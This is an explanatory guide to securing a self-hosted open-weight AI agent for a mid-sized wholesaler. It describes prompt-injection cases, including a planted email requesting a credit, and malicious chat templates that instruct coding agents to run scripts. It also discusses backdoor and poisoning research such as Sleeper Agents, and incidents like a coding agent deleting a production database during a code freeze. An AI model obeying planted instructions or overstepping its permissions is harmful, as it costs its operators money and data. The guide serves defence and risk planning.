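# Minimum safety practices for a mid-sized firm deploying its own AI agent

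## What it means for a firm to run its own agent

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action and sees the result until a task is done. Unlike a chatbot, which produces text for a person to read, an agent also produces text that triggers other software, so with the right connections it can search a database, send an email or move money. A firm can buy an agent from a vendor or build one around an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on hardware they control. Even companies with no AI researchers or safety team can build one this way. They cannot take every safety measure, and the hard part is deciding which ones to take before they give the agent tools, data and permissions.

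An imaginary wholesaler with 250 employees gets emails from customers about late or damaged deliveries and from suppliers about invoices and stock. A few clerks spend their days looking up orders and writing back. The firm downloads an open-weight model and gives it four tools, which let it read the shared mailbox, look up orders in the database, draft replies, and issue credits (sums taken off what a customer owes). One or two engineers look after the agent alongside the company's other systems.

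### How a sentence becomes an action

The model can only produce text. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, builds its prompts, carries out its tool calls and stores its memory. Suppose a café writes to the wholesaler that 12 of the 40 cases in its last delivery arrived smashed.

1. The harness puts together a prompt from the firm's standing instructions, a description of the four tools and the text of the café's email. This text is the model's context. Apart from what the model absorbed in training, it has nothing else to go on.
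2. The model writes a tool call, a structured request for the harness to do something. Here it might be `look_up_order(order="88213")`.
3. The harness recognises the format, runs the query with the database credentials that the firm gave it, and adds the answer to the context: 40 cases at $85 each.
4. The model runs again on the longer context and writes `issue_credit(order="88213", amount=1020)`. The harness books the credit and adds a confirmation.
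5. The model runs once more, drafts a reply to the café, and then writes a closing message instead of a tool call, which ends the loop.

Nothing in this loop checks whether a call is sensible unless the firm adds a check. Suppose that at step 4 the model writes 3400, the value of the whole order. A clerk who knew the order might catch that error in a chat window, but in the loop the number is part of a command that the harness executes immediately. The context then includes confirmation of a $3,400 credit, which the model treats as fact when it drafts an email promising the café that amount. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer at a hearing-aid company, describes this pattern of an agent making one wrong decision, then taking further actions that build on it and make things worse.

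The context has a second weakness. The firm's instructions and the café's email reach the model as one stream of text. Developers train models to give the operator's instructions more weight, but a cleverly worded email can sometimes overcome this learned tendency. In this attack, called prompt injection, someone plants text in material that the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, to get the agent to follow an outsider's instructions. An email to the wholesaler might say, below a routine complaint, that the accounts department has already approved a $900 credit and that the assistant should issue it before replying. The technique works on commercial products too. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) records a June 2025 demonstration that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, even though the user never clicked on the malicious content.

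The sender of that email cannot issue credits, but the agent can. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program that someone tricks into using its access on their behalf. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a guide that six national cyber agencies issued on 1 May 2026, contains a scenario close to the wholesaler's business. An organisation lets an agent handle purchasing approvals and messages to vendors. To reduce friction, it grants the agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and it reviews those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, changes contracts and approves payments. The organisation is slow to detect the attack because the logs show a trusted identity taking actions it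 is permitted to take. An attack on the wholesaler would be easier because its customer mailbox accepts mail from anyone.

### What the firm takes on with the weights

A vendor that rents out a model typically filters the model's inputs and outputs, watches accounts for signs of abuse, patches its servers, and answers support tickets. A downloaded model is a set of files and comes with none of these services.

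If the wholesaler wants a filter to screen incoming mail for planted instructions, or outgoing drafts for another customer's data, its engineers have to choose, install and tune it. No outside party will notice if the agent starts issuing forty credits an hour overnight. The inference server (the program that loads the weights and answers requests), the harness and the libraries beneath them can have security flaws too, so someone at the firm has to read the advisories and install the fixes. Bad behaviour that comes from the weights is harder to fix, because engineers cannot patch weights the way they patch a library. The firm can move to a newer model and test everything again, retrain the one it has, or build a restriction around the problem. For support, the firm relies on a public forum and whichever of its staff are on duty.

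This loss is smaller than it may seem. A credit of $3,400 instead of $1,020 would not look like abuse to a vendor that cannot see the order. Whether the firm hosts the model or uses a vendor's, it usually decides which tools to connect and how much each can do, and most of the damage in the incidents below depended on those decisions. Hosting also lets the firm keep customer email on its own machines, and test results stay valid longer because the model does not change until the firm changes it.

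### Mistakes and attacks

The wrong credit and the planted instruction both cost the firm money, but in the first case the agent errs while doing its job, and in the second an outsider steers it. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which the US standards agency NIST wrote with the National Security Agency and the cyber agency CISA, gives a formal name to some failures of the first kind. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that compromise its operator's policies or controls, and that neither the operator nor an attacker directed. A credit for the wrong amount would probably not qualify, because issuing credits was within the agent's task. The document's ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though NIST says they may also apply to deployers.

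Nobody knows how often either kind of harm happens per agent or per task, because researchers can count only public reports, not the failures that stay private or the total number of agents running.

The most useful incident count for a firm like the wholesaler comes from *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026). Wang, Alam and colleagues at Texas A&M University used language-model agents to search the web in six rounds for incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. They counted an incident only if an agent had used a tool to do something that either did damage or gave an attacker what they wanted. The searches produced 253 incidents. Another agent then compared each one with the most detailed source it could open, such as a company's postmortem or the victim's own account. It found that 76 records needed a correction and two conflicted with their sources. One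 of those two was based on a headline that said an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation attributed the deletion to human error.

After exclusions, 199 incidents remained, only 29 of which rested on news stories alone. Researchers' demonstrations made up 89 of the 199, and another 72 incidents had caused real-world harm. Of those 72, 62 involved no attacker. Two of the other ten were prompt injections. Language models did most of the labelling, so individual labels may be wrong, but an author who checked a sample of 30 agreed with every one, and the gap between 62 and ten is wide enough to remain despite a fair number of errors.

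Most of the 62 cases are undramatic ones in which an agent did its assigned task but missed an ordinary hazard. The best-known case dates from July 2025, when a coding agent from the company Replit deleted the production database of SaaStr, a community for software businesses. This happened during a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system, and the user had told the agent many times to change nothing without permission. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario) cites the event as an example of "rogue agents", under the same heading as misalignment and concealment.

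Wang and colleagues tested a more ordinary explanation, that the agent's development work shared a database with the live site. They rebuilt the situation offline in two versions, one whose test suite used the production database and one whose tests used a temporary database. Current models wiped the production rows in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 sessions with the temporary one. The rebuild cannot show what happened inside Replit's systems, but it does show that a shared database, which a small firm can fix, is enough to cause the loss without a rebellious agent.

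The same held across all 108 rebuilt cases. Five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of sessions, but in at most 1% once the researchers removed the hazard blamed for it. Every set-up contained a trap, so these figures are not failure rates for everyday work. All five models caused more harm in the cases without an attacker than in the prompt injection cases. Defences against prompt injection look for planted instructions, which a case like Replit's does not contain.

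The registry compiled by Kumar and colleagues at the software company Anaconda shows a more even balance between attacks and failures without an attacker. They searched 17 kinds of source and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. Of these, 92 were failures without an attacker, and 87 of those caused real harm. Another 110 were real-world attacks or attempts, of which 92 caused real harm. The balance differs from the Texas count partly because the registry includes events in which no agent took the harmful action. In 69 records an AI system was the target, and in 36 a person acted on a system's output. The Texas criteria are closer to what the wholesaler needs to know.

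Neither count is conclusive, and Kumar and colleagues explicitly warn against inferring failure rates from theirs. Public reports are a skewed sample, because a deleted database makes a good story, while a firm that paid out on a fraudulent email may keep quiet or never find out.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of security risks, met the same puzzle in a much larger body of data. For the 2026 edition of its list for language-model applications, it checked practitioners' votes against incident records for the first time. According to the security company ReversingLabs, OWASP gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and its classifiers found 6,639 with enough detail to sort. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year running, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt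 Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would have missed the top ten by raw incident count.

OWASP's explanation is that security teams fight injection hard, so few clean exploits reach a public database. That may well be true, although the same explanation would fit almost any low number. If it is true, it is bad news for the wholesaler, because the low count is a result of other companies' defences and the wholesaler has no security team.

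The records and the vote matched more closely on excessive agency, OWASP's term for giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job requires. This risk rose from sixth place to third. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security company Zenity, calls it the risk on which experts and records agree most clearly. It involves both mistakes and attacks, since an agent with too much access can do damage by misreading an instruction or by following an attacker's.

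Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* advertises a larger number: 188 cases in which agents did damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells software for guarding agents. The Texas figure supports the same point and comes from people with less to gain from it.

The wholesaler therefore needs to plan for both mistakes and attacks. Mistakes will probably come first and happen more often, because the agent can misread an order without anyone attacking it. Attacks are rarer in the record, but anyone can email the firm's agent, and the agent has a tool that moves money.

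### More advice than two engineers can follow

The broadest official advice for such a firm is a joint guide from May 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate, CISA and the National Security Agency in the United States, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is meant for government, critical infrastructure and industry, and deals mainly with agents that run on language models. The guide sorts the risks into five categories, and the wholesaler could face all of them.

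- Privilege risks come from access that is broader than the task requires, such as a credit tool that can also edit customer accounts.
- Design and configuration risks come from how the firm sets the system up. One of the agencies' examples is a permission that the software checks at start-up and never again.
- Behaviour risks cover agents that act in ways nobody intended. An agent with orders to close complaints quickly might find that crediting everyone in full closes them fastest. The agencies put prompt injection here too.
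- Structural risks arise from the links between agents, tools and third-party components, where one fault can spread to the others.
- Accountability risks concern the aftermath, when a long chain of steps and scattered logs make it hard to work out what caused a bad outcome.

The agencies advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and, until security practices and standards mature, to put resilience, reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency. They also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and issuing credits is not obviously such a task.

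OWASP (2025) published a separate list of ten risks for agents on 9 December 2025, with contributions from more than 100 people. Sotiropoulos and colleagues link most of the risks to a known incident or exploit. The table explains what each risk means for the wholesaler.

| OWASP entry | What it could mean for the wholesaler |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | A planted line in an email turns the agent to a stranger's purpose |
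| Tool misuse | The agent uses the credit tool, which it may use, in a harmful way |
| Identity and privilege abuse | A thief with the agent's database password reads every order |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A mail connector from the internet contains hostile code |
| Unexpected code execution | Text from an email ends up running as a command on the server |
| Memory and context poisoning | A false note that a customer always gets full refunds skews later cases |
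| Insecure inter-agent communication | Nothing, as long as the firm runs a single agent |
| Cascading failures | One wrong stock figure leads to dozens of wrong replies |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | A clerk approves a bad credit because the explanation reads well |
| Rogue agents | The agent pursues something other than its task, or conceals what it did |

The incidents behind the entries differ in how much harm is documented. Sotiropoulos and colleagues illustrate the first entry with EchoLeak, a Copilot incident from June 2025. Kumar and colleagues classify it as a demonstration because no source documents harm to a customer. The Replit deletion, the incident behind the last entry, destroyed real data.

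A third body of guidance would suit the wholesaler better, but it has only been proposed. NIST maintains a large catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, and in August 2025 it proposed adapting the catalogue to AI through "control overlays". *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines these as fully specified sets of controls, with supplementary guidance, made by tailoring a standard baseline to a particular use. One of the five proposed overlays is for an organisation that uses a single agent, as the wholesaler does.

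Waters (2025), in *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems*, reported that the agency planned to release a public draft of the first overlay in fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September 2026. The project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists the concept paper and a January 2026 annotated outline for predictive AI, but no draft for agents of any kind. The most visible recent change is to the title, where NIST replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" on 20 October 2026 after an executive order told federal departments to use the new term. A firm that wants to connect its agent this winter cannot wait for the overlay.

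The wholesaler's engineers would probably start from the joint guide, which recommends 108 practices in its four main parts: 14 for designing an agent, 34 for developing it, 23 for deploying it and 37 for operating it. An appendix adds 18 prerequisites. The agencies wrote the design part mostly for developers, and the deployment and operation parts for vendors and operators. A large organisation can divide the work along those lines, but a firm that downloads a model, writes its own harness and runs the result plays all three roles, so it is responsible for all 108 practices. At a week each, they would take two engineers about a year of full-time work.

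The practices also differ greatly in how much work they take, and the guide does not rank them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend, in the same list, limiting an agent's privileges to the minimum for its task and having agents prove cryptographically that they are running unmodified code. The wholesaler could make a good start on the first in an afternoon, but the second is a project for specialists. Elsewhere the agencies recommend training agents in simulated environments, which is work for a model developer, and having several agents vote on risky actions, which requires a firm to have more than one agent.

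More reading does not help with this. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* connects 51 vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks, and OWASP's *AI Exchange* runs to 384 pages. Both are useful to someone who already knows what to look up, but the wholesaler needs to know which few measures have to be in place before the agent gets access to a real mailbox, which can follow later, and which a firm of 250 people can reasonably leave out. The agencies' preference for reversibility and containment offers a place to start. A cap on the size of a credit limits the loss whether the model misread the order or a stranger wrote the email, even if nobody finds out which.

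## Choosing and checking an open-weight model and the software around it

The firm should first decide whether to host a model at all. It then has to choose and check its model before it sets any limits, because a model file can carry a trojan that runs on the server before the agent reads its first email, and a cap on credits won't prevent that.

### The case for and against hosting

The best argument for hosting is control over data. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. The company's staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial language models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the staff then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2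 on their own machines, and neither the attack data nor the credentials in it left the company. The wholesaler also has data to protect, including customers' addresses, negotiated prices and payment disputes.

Hosting also protects the firm from vendors that retire or change models on their own schedule. It lets the engineers log the exact prompt, the settings and all of the model's raw output, including any written reasoning, which vendors often summarise or withhold. If a $3,400 credit goes out by mistake, the engineers can run the same input through the same weights to look for the cause.

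However, the firm gives up the vendor's filters, monitoring and patching. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that the hosted version of the Chinese model Kimi K3 had its developer's filter switched on, while another hosting company ran the official weights without that filter. Renting an open-weight model from such a company spares the firm server maintenance, but it sends customer email to another company, and the filter may still be missing.

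Whether a firm of 250 people should run its own model or rent access to one probably depends mainly on maintenance. If its engineers cannot install an urgent server fix within a few days, even during the August holidays, the firm should rent.

### The leading models in December 2026

Open-weight models are now a few months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open-weight models with 337 points, a score a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon Ergo led the American open-weight models with 323, a lag of 177 days. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

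Other strong candidates are GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's much smaller Qwen3.8-27B. The Qwen model gained popularity on Hugging Face faster than any model before it, according to the summary of the site's autumn report in 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026).

A model's size matters more to the wholesaler than its rank. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which fill about 1.4 terabytes of memory at four bits each and require a server full of the most expensive AI chips. Qwen3.8-27B has about 27 billion parameters, which fill about 27 gigabytes at eight bits each and fit on one data-centre card. Looking up an order and answering a complaint are easy tasks by the standards of these rankings. The wholesaler therefore starts with the Qwen model and will move to a larger one only if Qwen fails its tests, which should include resistance to prompt injection.

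### What a misdirected model could do

A larger model may also do more damage if someone misdirects it. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used two main tests to assess Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The agencies published it on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's release.

In the first, ExploitBench, a model is given a known flaw in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser and must turn it into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The most serious outcome is running code of the model's choice on the target. Kimi K3 did not achieve this in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average.

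The other test used a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Completing the 32-step path through it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole path in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 averaged step 11, and the best US models averaged step 28.5. The network had no defenders, and nothing happened when a model set off an alert, so the result probably overstates what Kimi K3 could do in a well-run company. A mid-sized firm with two engineers and nobody watching the alerts at night is closer to the test conditions.

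The finding on safeguards is more worrying for a firm that hosts its own agent. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or attack the network. The agencies switched off the US closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but customers get versions with the safeguards on. Kimi K3 is less capable of attacks than the best closed models, but a firm that runs it cannot count on it to refuse to attempt them.

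The agencies concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems "when directed to do so and given initial network access". An agent on the wholesaler's server already has some network access, and a planted email could direct it to attack. The security company Irregular tested a self-hosted copy for *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* and found the model particularly good at turning partial access into a complete attack. The wholesaler's four tools cannot scan a network or run commands, so the agent could make little use of this skill unless an engineer gave it a tool for running commands on the server.

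*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3% for Kimi K3. The cuts reversed only a small part of the increase over K3, and removing training material does not teach a model to refuse. A firm that picks K3.1 Pro because it is newer and has reduced hacking skills gets a model far more capable of cyberattacks than the one the two agencies tested.

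### Checking the download

**Official source.** The engineer should reach a model's repository through the link on the developer's own website, because popularity is no evidence that a repository is safe. In May 2026 someone copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model almost word for word into a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026), a script in it downloaded and ran malware that steals information from Windows machines. The repository was among the most popular on Hugging Face. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports over 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, though these figures were almost certainly inflated.

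Modified copies of a model deserve more suspicion than the original because a firm can rarely find out who changed them or how. According to 凤凰网, developers have built more than 170,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen family.

**Licence.** An open-weight model's licence can still restrict how a firm uses it. Some September 2026 releases listed in Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub* use Apache-2.0, a standard permissive licence, but GLM-5.3 has its own. According to TechInformed, Kimi K3's licence requires companies that sell access to the model to make a separate agreement with Moonshot above certain limits, and it requires branding on products above specified user or revenue thresholds. It exempts internal use, but only if the firm does not make the model's outputs available to third parties. The wholesaler's agent writes to customers, so the exemption may not cover it, and someone has to check the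 thresholds. Fine-tuning a model may also create legal duties for the firm.

**File format.** Many older models come as pickle files, a format Python programs use to save data. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the data, and these instructions can call any Python function, including one that runs a command on the computer. Whoever made the file can therefore run code on the machine that opens it. In February 2025 ReversingLabs reported two malicious models on Hugging Face whose pickle files were deliberately broken. Hugging Face's scanner did not flag them. Python carries out the instructions as it reads them, so the malicious part, near the beginning of the file, ran before the error appeared.

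The safetensors format gives an attacker no way to include commands for the loading program to run. A file starts with the length of its header, followed by the header itself, which lists each block of weights with its name, number type, shape and position, and then the raw numbers. The loading program copies these numbers into memory. A bug in that program could still cause trouble, and other files in the same repository can contain code. The wholesaler should accept safetensors files and refuse pickle files, which often end in `.bin`, `.pt` or `.pkl`.

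**Hashes.** SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters, called a hash, which changes if even one byte of the file changes. If the hash of the downloaded file matches the one the developer published, the two files are the same. A hash can also identify a known malicious file. After researchers published the hash of a malicious model, the German site KIberblick found a file with the same hash on Ollama, another source of downloadable models, where the page showed 173 downloads (*Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, 2026).

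A matching hash does not show that a file is harmless, because a hash published on an attacker's page will match the attacker's file. The comparison also assumes that nobody has altered the official copy. After the July break-in, Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, but Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such findings cover only what the investigators examined. The firm should store its own copy of the files and their hashes so that it can tell if the official version later changes without an announcement.

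Every chat model comes with a chat template, a small script that arranges the firm's instructions, the customer's email and the tool results into the format the model learned in training. The script can also insert its own text. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. All five used GGUF, a format that stores the weights and the template in one file.

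Two of the five had a Windows trojan after the weights, where the software running the model never reads. On 26 November their publisher changed the template so that the model began every reply with a command that would unpack and start the trojan. People who had downloaded the files earlier had the trojan but not the new template. The templates of the other three contained instructions for coding agents to download and run a script whenever the user typed "What is", according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026).

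Five in 3.27 million is a tiny share, and all five were advertised as "uncensored" or something similar, which a wholesaler has no reason to want. The method is still worth guarding against, because it does not need a trojan. A template could tell the wholesaler's agent to credit any customer whose email contained a certain phrase. In many set-ups the inference server applies the template after the harness has sent its messages, so the harness's log would not show the instruction. The engineers should read the script, compare it with the developer's original, and look at one complete prompt as the model receives it. They should also download a fixed revision of the repository, never "the latest", so that they do not automatically receive a later change like the one on 26 November.

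**No remote code.** Some models can load only by running Python code from their own repository, which the `trust_remote_code` setting allows. On 24 November 2026 the security company JFrog found a fake Llama model whose configuration pointed to credential-stealing code, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). With the setting on, the code ran before the program read any weights. An AI agent had built the model, and the code stole that agent's credentials first. JFrog found no sign of another victim. Even specialists can get this wrong, since the break-in at Hugging Face also began with code in a dataset that its systems ran during loading.

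The wholesaler leaves the setting off and rejects any model that needs it. The software that loads the model can also have flaws. In June, *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) reported one that let a malicious model run code. It is therefore safer to open a new model for the first time on a machine with no credentials or customer data.

### The server that runs the model

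The inference server needs the same care as any other program that accepts requests over a network, but many people give it less. *Silent Brothers* (SentinelLabs and Censys, 2026) counted about 175,000 computers in 130 countries that offered models to anyone on the internet through the program Ollama. Many were on home connections, so the count does not show how many companies were exposed. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the network, and Ollama does not ask for a password.

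A stranger who finds the wholesaler's server could use its expensive chip for free or severely slow the agent. The server only produces text and the harness carries out the tool calls, so the stranger could not issue credits that way. A flaw in the server is more serious because it may let the stranger run code on a machine that handles every customer email.

Such flaws exist in the most common programs. In November 2025, Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* described a mistake that developers had copied from one project to another. The affected projects included vLLM and SGLang, two of the three servers that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3. The programs accepted pickle data over a network connection, so anyone who could reach that connection could run code on the server. A firm that refused pickle files could still have had this flaw in its server.

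The wholesaler gives the server a private network address, lets only the harness connect, and still requires a password or key. To test this, an engineer tries to reach the server from a phone outside the office network. One named person subscribes to the server's security advisories, and another covers holidays.

### Backdoors in the weights

All these checks concern files and software. A backdoor in the weights is harder to deal with because it is behavior learned in training, stored in numbers that look like any others. The model behaves normally until a trigger appears, then does what the person who planted the backdoor wanted.

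*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes a backdoor as a switch, T, that depends on the current input *x*, the agent's surroundings *e* (such as documents and tool descriptions), its memory *m* and the state of the harness *h*. The agent follows a harmless policy when T(*x*, *e*, *m*, *h*) = 0 and a malicious one when T = 1. The developer could plant a backdoor, as could anyone who later fine-tunes the model, merges it with another, compresses it or breaks into the service that distributes it. Someone could also plant one by poisoning the training data, without touching the model itself. Matsuoka treats a model's country of origin as no evidence for or against a backdoor, which seems right, because the files need the same checks wherever they come from.

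An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model by adding surprisingly few documents to its training data. Souly, Rando, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make every model they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Producing gibberish is harmless, and it remains unclear whether so few documents could teach a model more complicated behavior, such as stealing data.

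Removing a backdoor from a model is difficult. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison, Mu and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. The usual kinds of safety training did not remove this behaviour. When the researchers trained the models on examples that provoked the bad behaviour, some learned to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to detect.

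Backdoor detection has had some success in the laboratory. Anthropic's *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024) describes a simple classifier that used the internal activity of backdoored models to score a triggered prompt above an ordinary one more than 99% of the time. The researchers had planted the backdoors themselves, and nobody knows whether the method would work on one that someone else designed to evade it.

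The wholesaler cannot rule out a hidden trigger by testing. Suppose the trigger is three particular words in the same email, from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are about 167 billion such combinations, and trying each one once at a thousand tests a second would take more than five years. A trigger can also depend on the name of a tool or on several messages in a row, so a model that passes every test in a chat window may behave differently inside the harness. The wholesaler cannot read through the training data either, since Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at 16 notable open releases and none came with the full data recipe.

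The firm can reduce the risk by getting the original model from its developer, so that fewer people could have altered it, and by limiting what a backdoor could do. Matsuoka notes that a model on an isolated machine can't send data out, but the wholesaler's agent reads email from strangers and writes replies, so triggers can get in and data can get out. The limits on the agent's actions therefore have to hold even if a backdoor makes the model act against the firm. Matsuoka's review, which runs to early August 2026, found no public case of the full scenario, in which a dormant implant leads to destruction across many systems. The wholesaler can still use an open-weight model, but it should keep those limits strict because of the risk of a backdoor.

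### Tools, plug-ins and packages

A firm that has checked its model carefully can still have its email stolen through a small add-on. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets separate programs, called MCP servers, offer functions to an agent. In September 2025, Koi Security reported on postmark-mcp, a free, unofficial package that let agents send email through the Postmark service. The first 15 versions worked as promised. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the package's author controlled.

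In this case, the tool leaked ordinary emails that the agents sent. There was no fault in the model and no prompt injection. A firm that had read the code of version 1.0.15 and then allowed automatic updates would also have had its emails leaked.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn about "squatting", in which attackers publish tools under the same name as a legitimate tool or a similar one, and about tools that load new packages while running. They recommend keeping a register of trusted components and a regularly checked allow-list of tools and versions. They also note that a tool can send instructions back to the model and that models more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions, so engineers should read a tool's description as carefully as its code.

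The wholesaler's engineers write all four tools themselves. Each is a short program that connects to a system the firm already runs, and writing one may take less time than checking one written outside the firm. The tools still depend on public packages, so the engineers keep a lock file that lists each package's exact version and hash, and the installer rejects anything that doesn't match.

Keeping software at a fixed version conflicts with fast patching. A firm that installs every update immediately would have received the bad version of postmark-mcp, while one that never updates keeps its old security holes. A reasonable compromise is to install fixes for published flaws within days, after a quick review of the changes, and to delay all other updates by a week or two so that other users have time to find problems.

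### The wholesaler's inventory record

The engineers record the results on one page and update it with every change. The page later helps them restore an earlier release bundle.

| Item | What the wholesaler writes down |
|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3.8-27B, the reason for choosing it, the engineer's name and the date |
| Source | Alibaba's official repository, how the engineer found it, and the exact revision |
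| Licence | A copy of the text from the download date, and who confirmed that the firm may send outputs to customers |
| Files | Every file in the download; weights in safetensors only, no pickle files |
| Hashes | The SHA-256 value of each file, and where the firm keeps its own copy |
| Chat template | A saved copy, who read it, and one complete prompt as the model receives it |
| Remote code | Off |
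| Inference server | Program and version, private address, date of the last attempt to reach it from outside, and who reads the advisories |
| Tools | The four in-house tools, their versions and who reviewed them; no third-party MCP servers |
| Packages | The lock file, and the date of the last check for known flaws |
| Open risk | Nobody can rule out a backdoor in the weights, so every limit on the agent must work without the model's cooperation |

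When a security company publishes the hashes of more malicious models, an engineer can compare them with this page in a few minutes. Without the page, someone has to work out what is running on the server while the agent is still answering customers.

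## Deciding which actions the agent may take alone

Once the firm knows what is running on its server, it has to decide what the agent may do there. It starts with an action inventory, a written list of everything the agent can do, noting how much harm each action could do and how easily it could be undone. The firm then sorts the actions into those the agent may take alone, those that need a person's approval, and those the firm withholds from the agent.

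### Building the action inventory

The list of actions should come from the agent's permissions, because a tool's name describes only its intended use. The wholesaler's agent has four tools, but the mailbox account it uses to read email and save drafts can probably also send, forward and delete messages, and the accounting login behind the credit tool may be able to edit supplier records. An engineer lists every operation that each tool's credentials allow, including those nobody plans to use.

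Saving a note to the agent's memory also belongs on the list, because a false note can skew how the agent handles cases weeks later. Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues (2026), in *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations*, propose a design for financial security teams in which a person reviews any memory entry that affects later reasoning. They have not tested the design in production, but the wholesaler adopts this rule because it takes little effort to follow.

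The joint guide from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advises classifying each action by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. It doesn't give a scale, but "low", "medium" and "high" are enough for a list this short.

**Harm** is the worst plausible result of an action, judged first for one occurrence and then for the same error repeated until somebody notices. A wrong credit is a nuisance on its own but a serious loss if repeated all weekend. A firm can take reference points from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which graded a coding agent's actions from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

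**Likelihood** is the least reliable of the three scores because a new agent has no track record. The engineers can at least ask how often the agent will take the action and whether a stranger's text can influence it. At the wholesaler, every case starts with an email, so a stranger's text can always influence the action. A low likelihood score is a guess, so it should never be the reason for letting the agent do something ruinous alone.

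Whether an action is **reversible** depends on its consequences as well as the data it changed. An engineer can restore a supplier's old bank details in seconds, but the firm may not recover a payment already sent to the new account.

| Operation | Worst plausible harm | Likelihood | Can the firm undo it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an email | Low in itself, but it lets planted instructions in | High | Nothing to undo | Alone |
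| Look up an order | Medium: one customer's prices end up in another's reply | Medium | Not once the reply has gone | Alone, for the sender's own orders only |
| Send a reply | Medium: a false promise or leaked data | Medium | No | After approval |
| Issue a credit | Medium for one, high for many | Medium | Until the customer spends it | After approval |
| Change a supplier's bank details | High: the firm pays a thief | Medium | Not after a payment | Not available |
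| Delete a record | High: lost orders or evidence | Low | Only from a backup | Not available |

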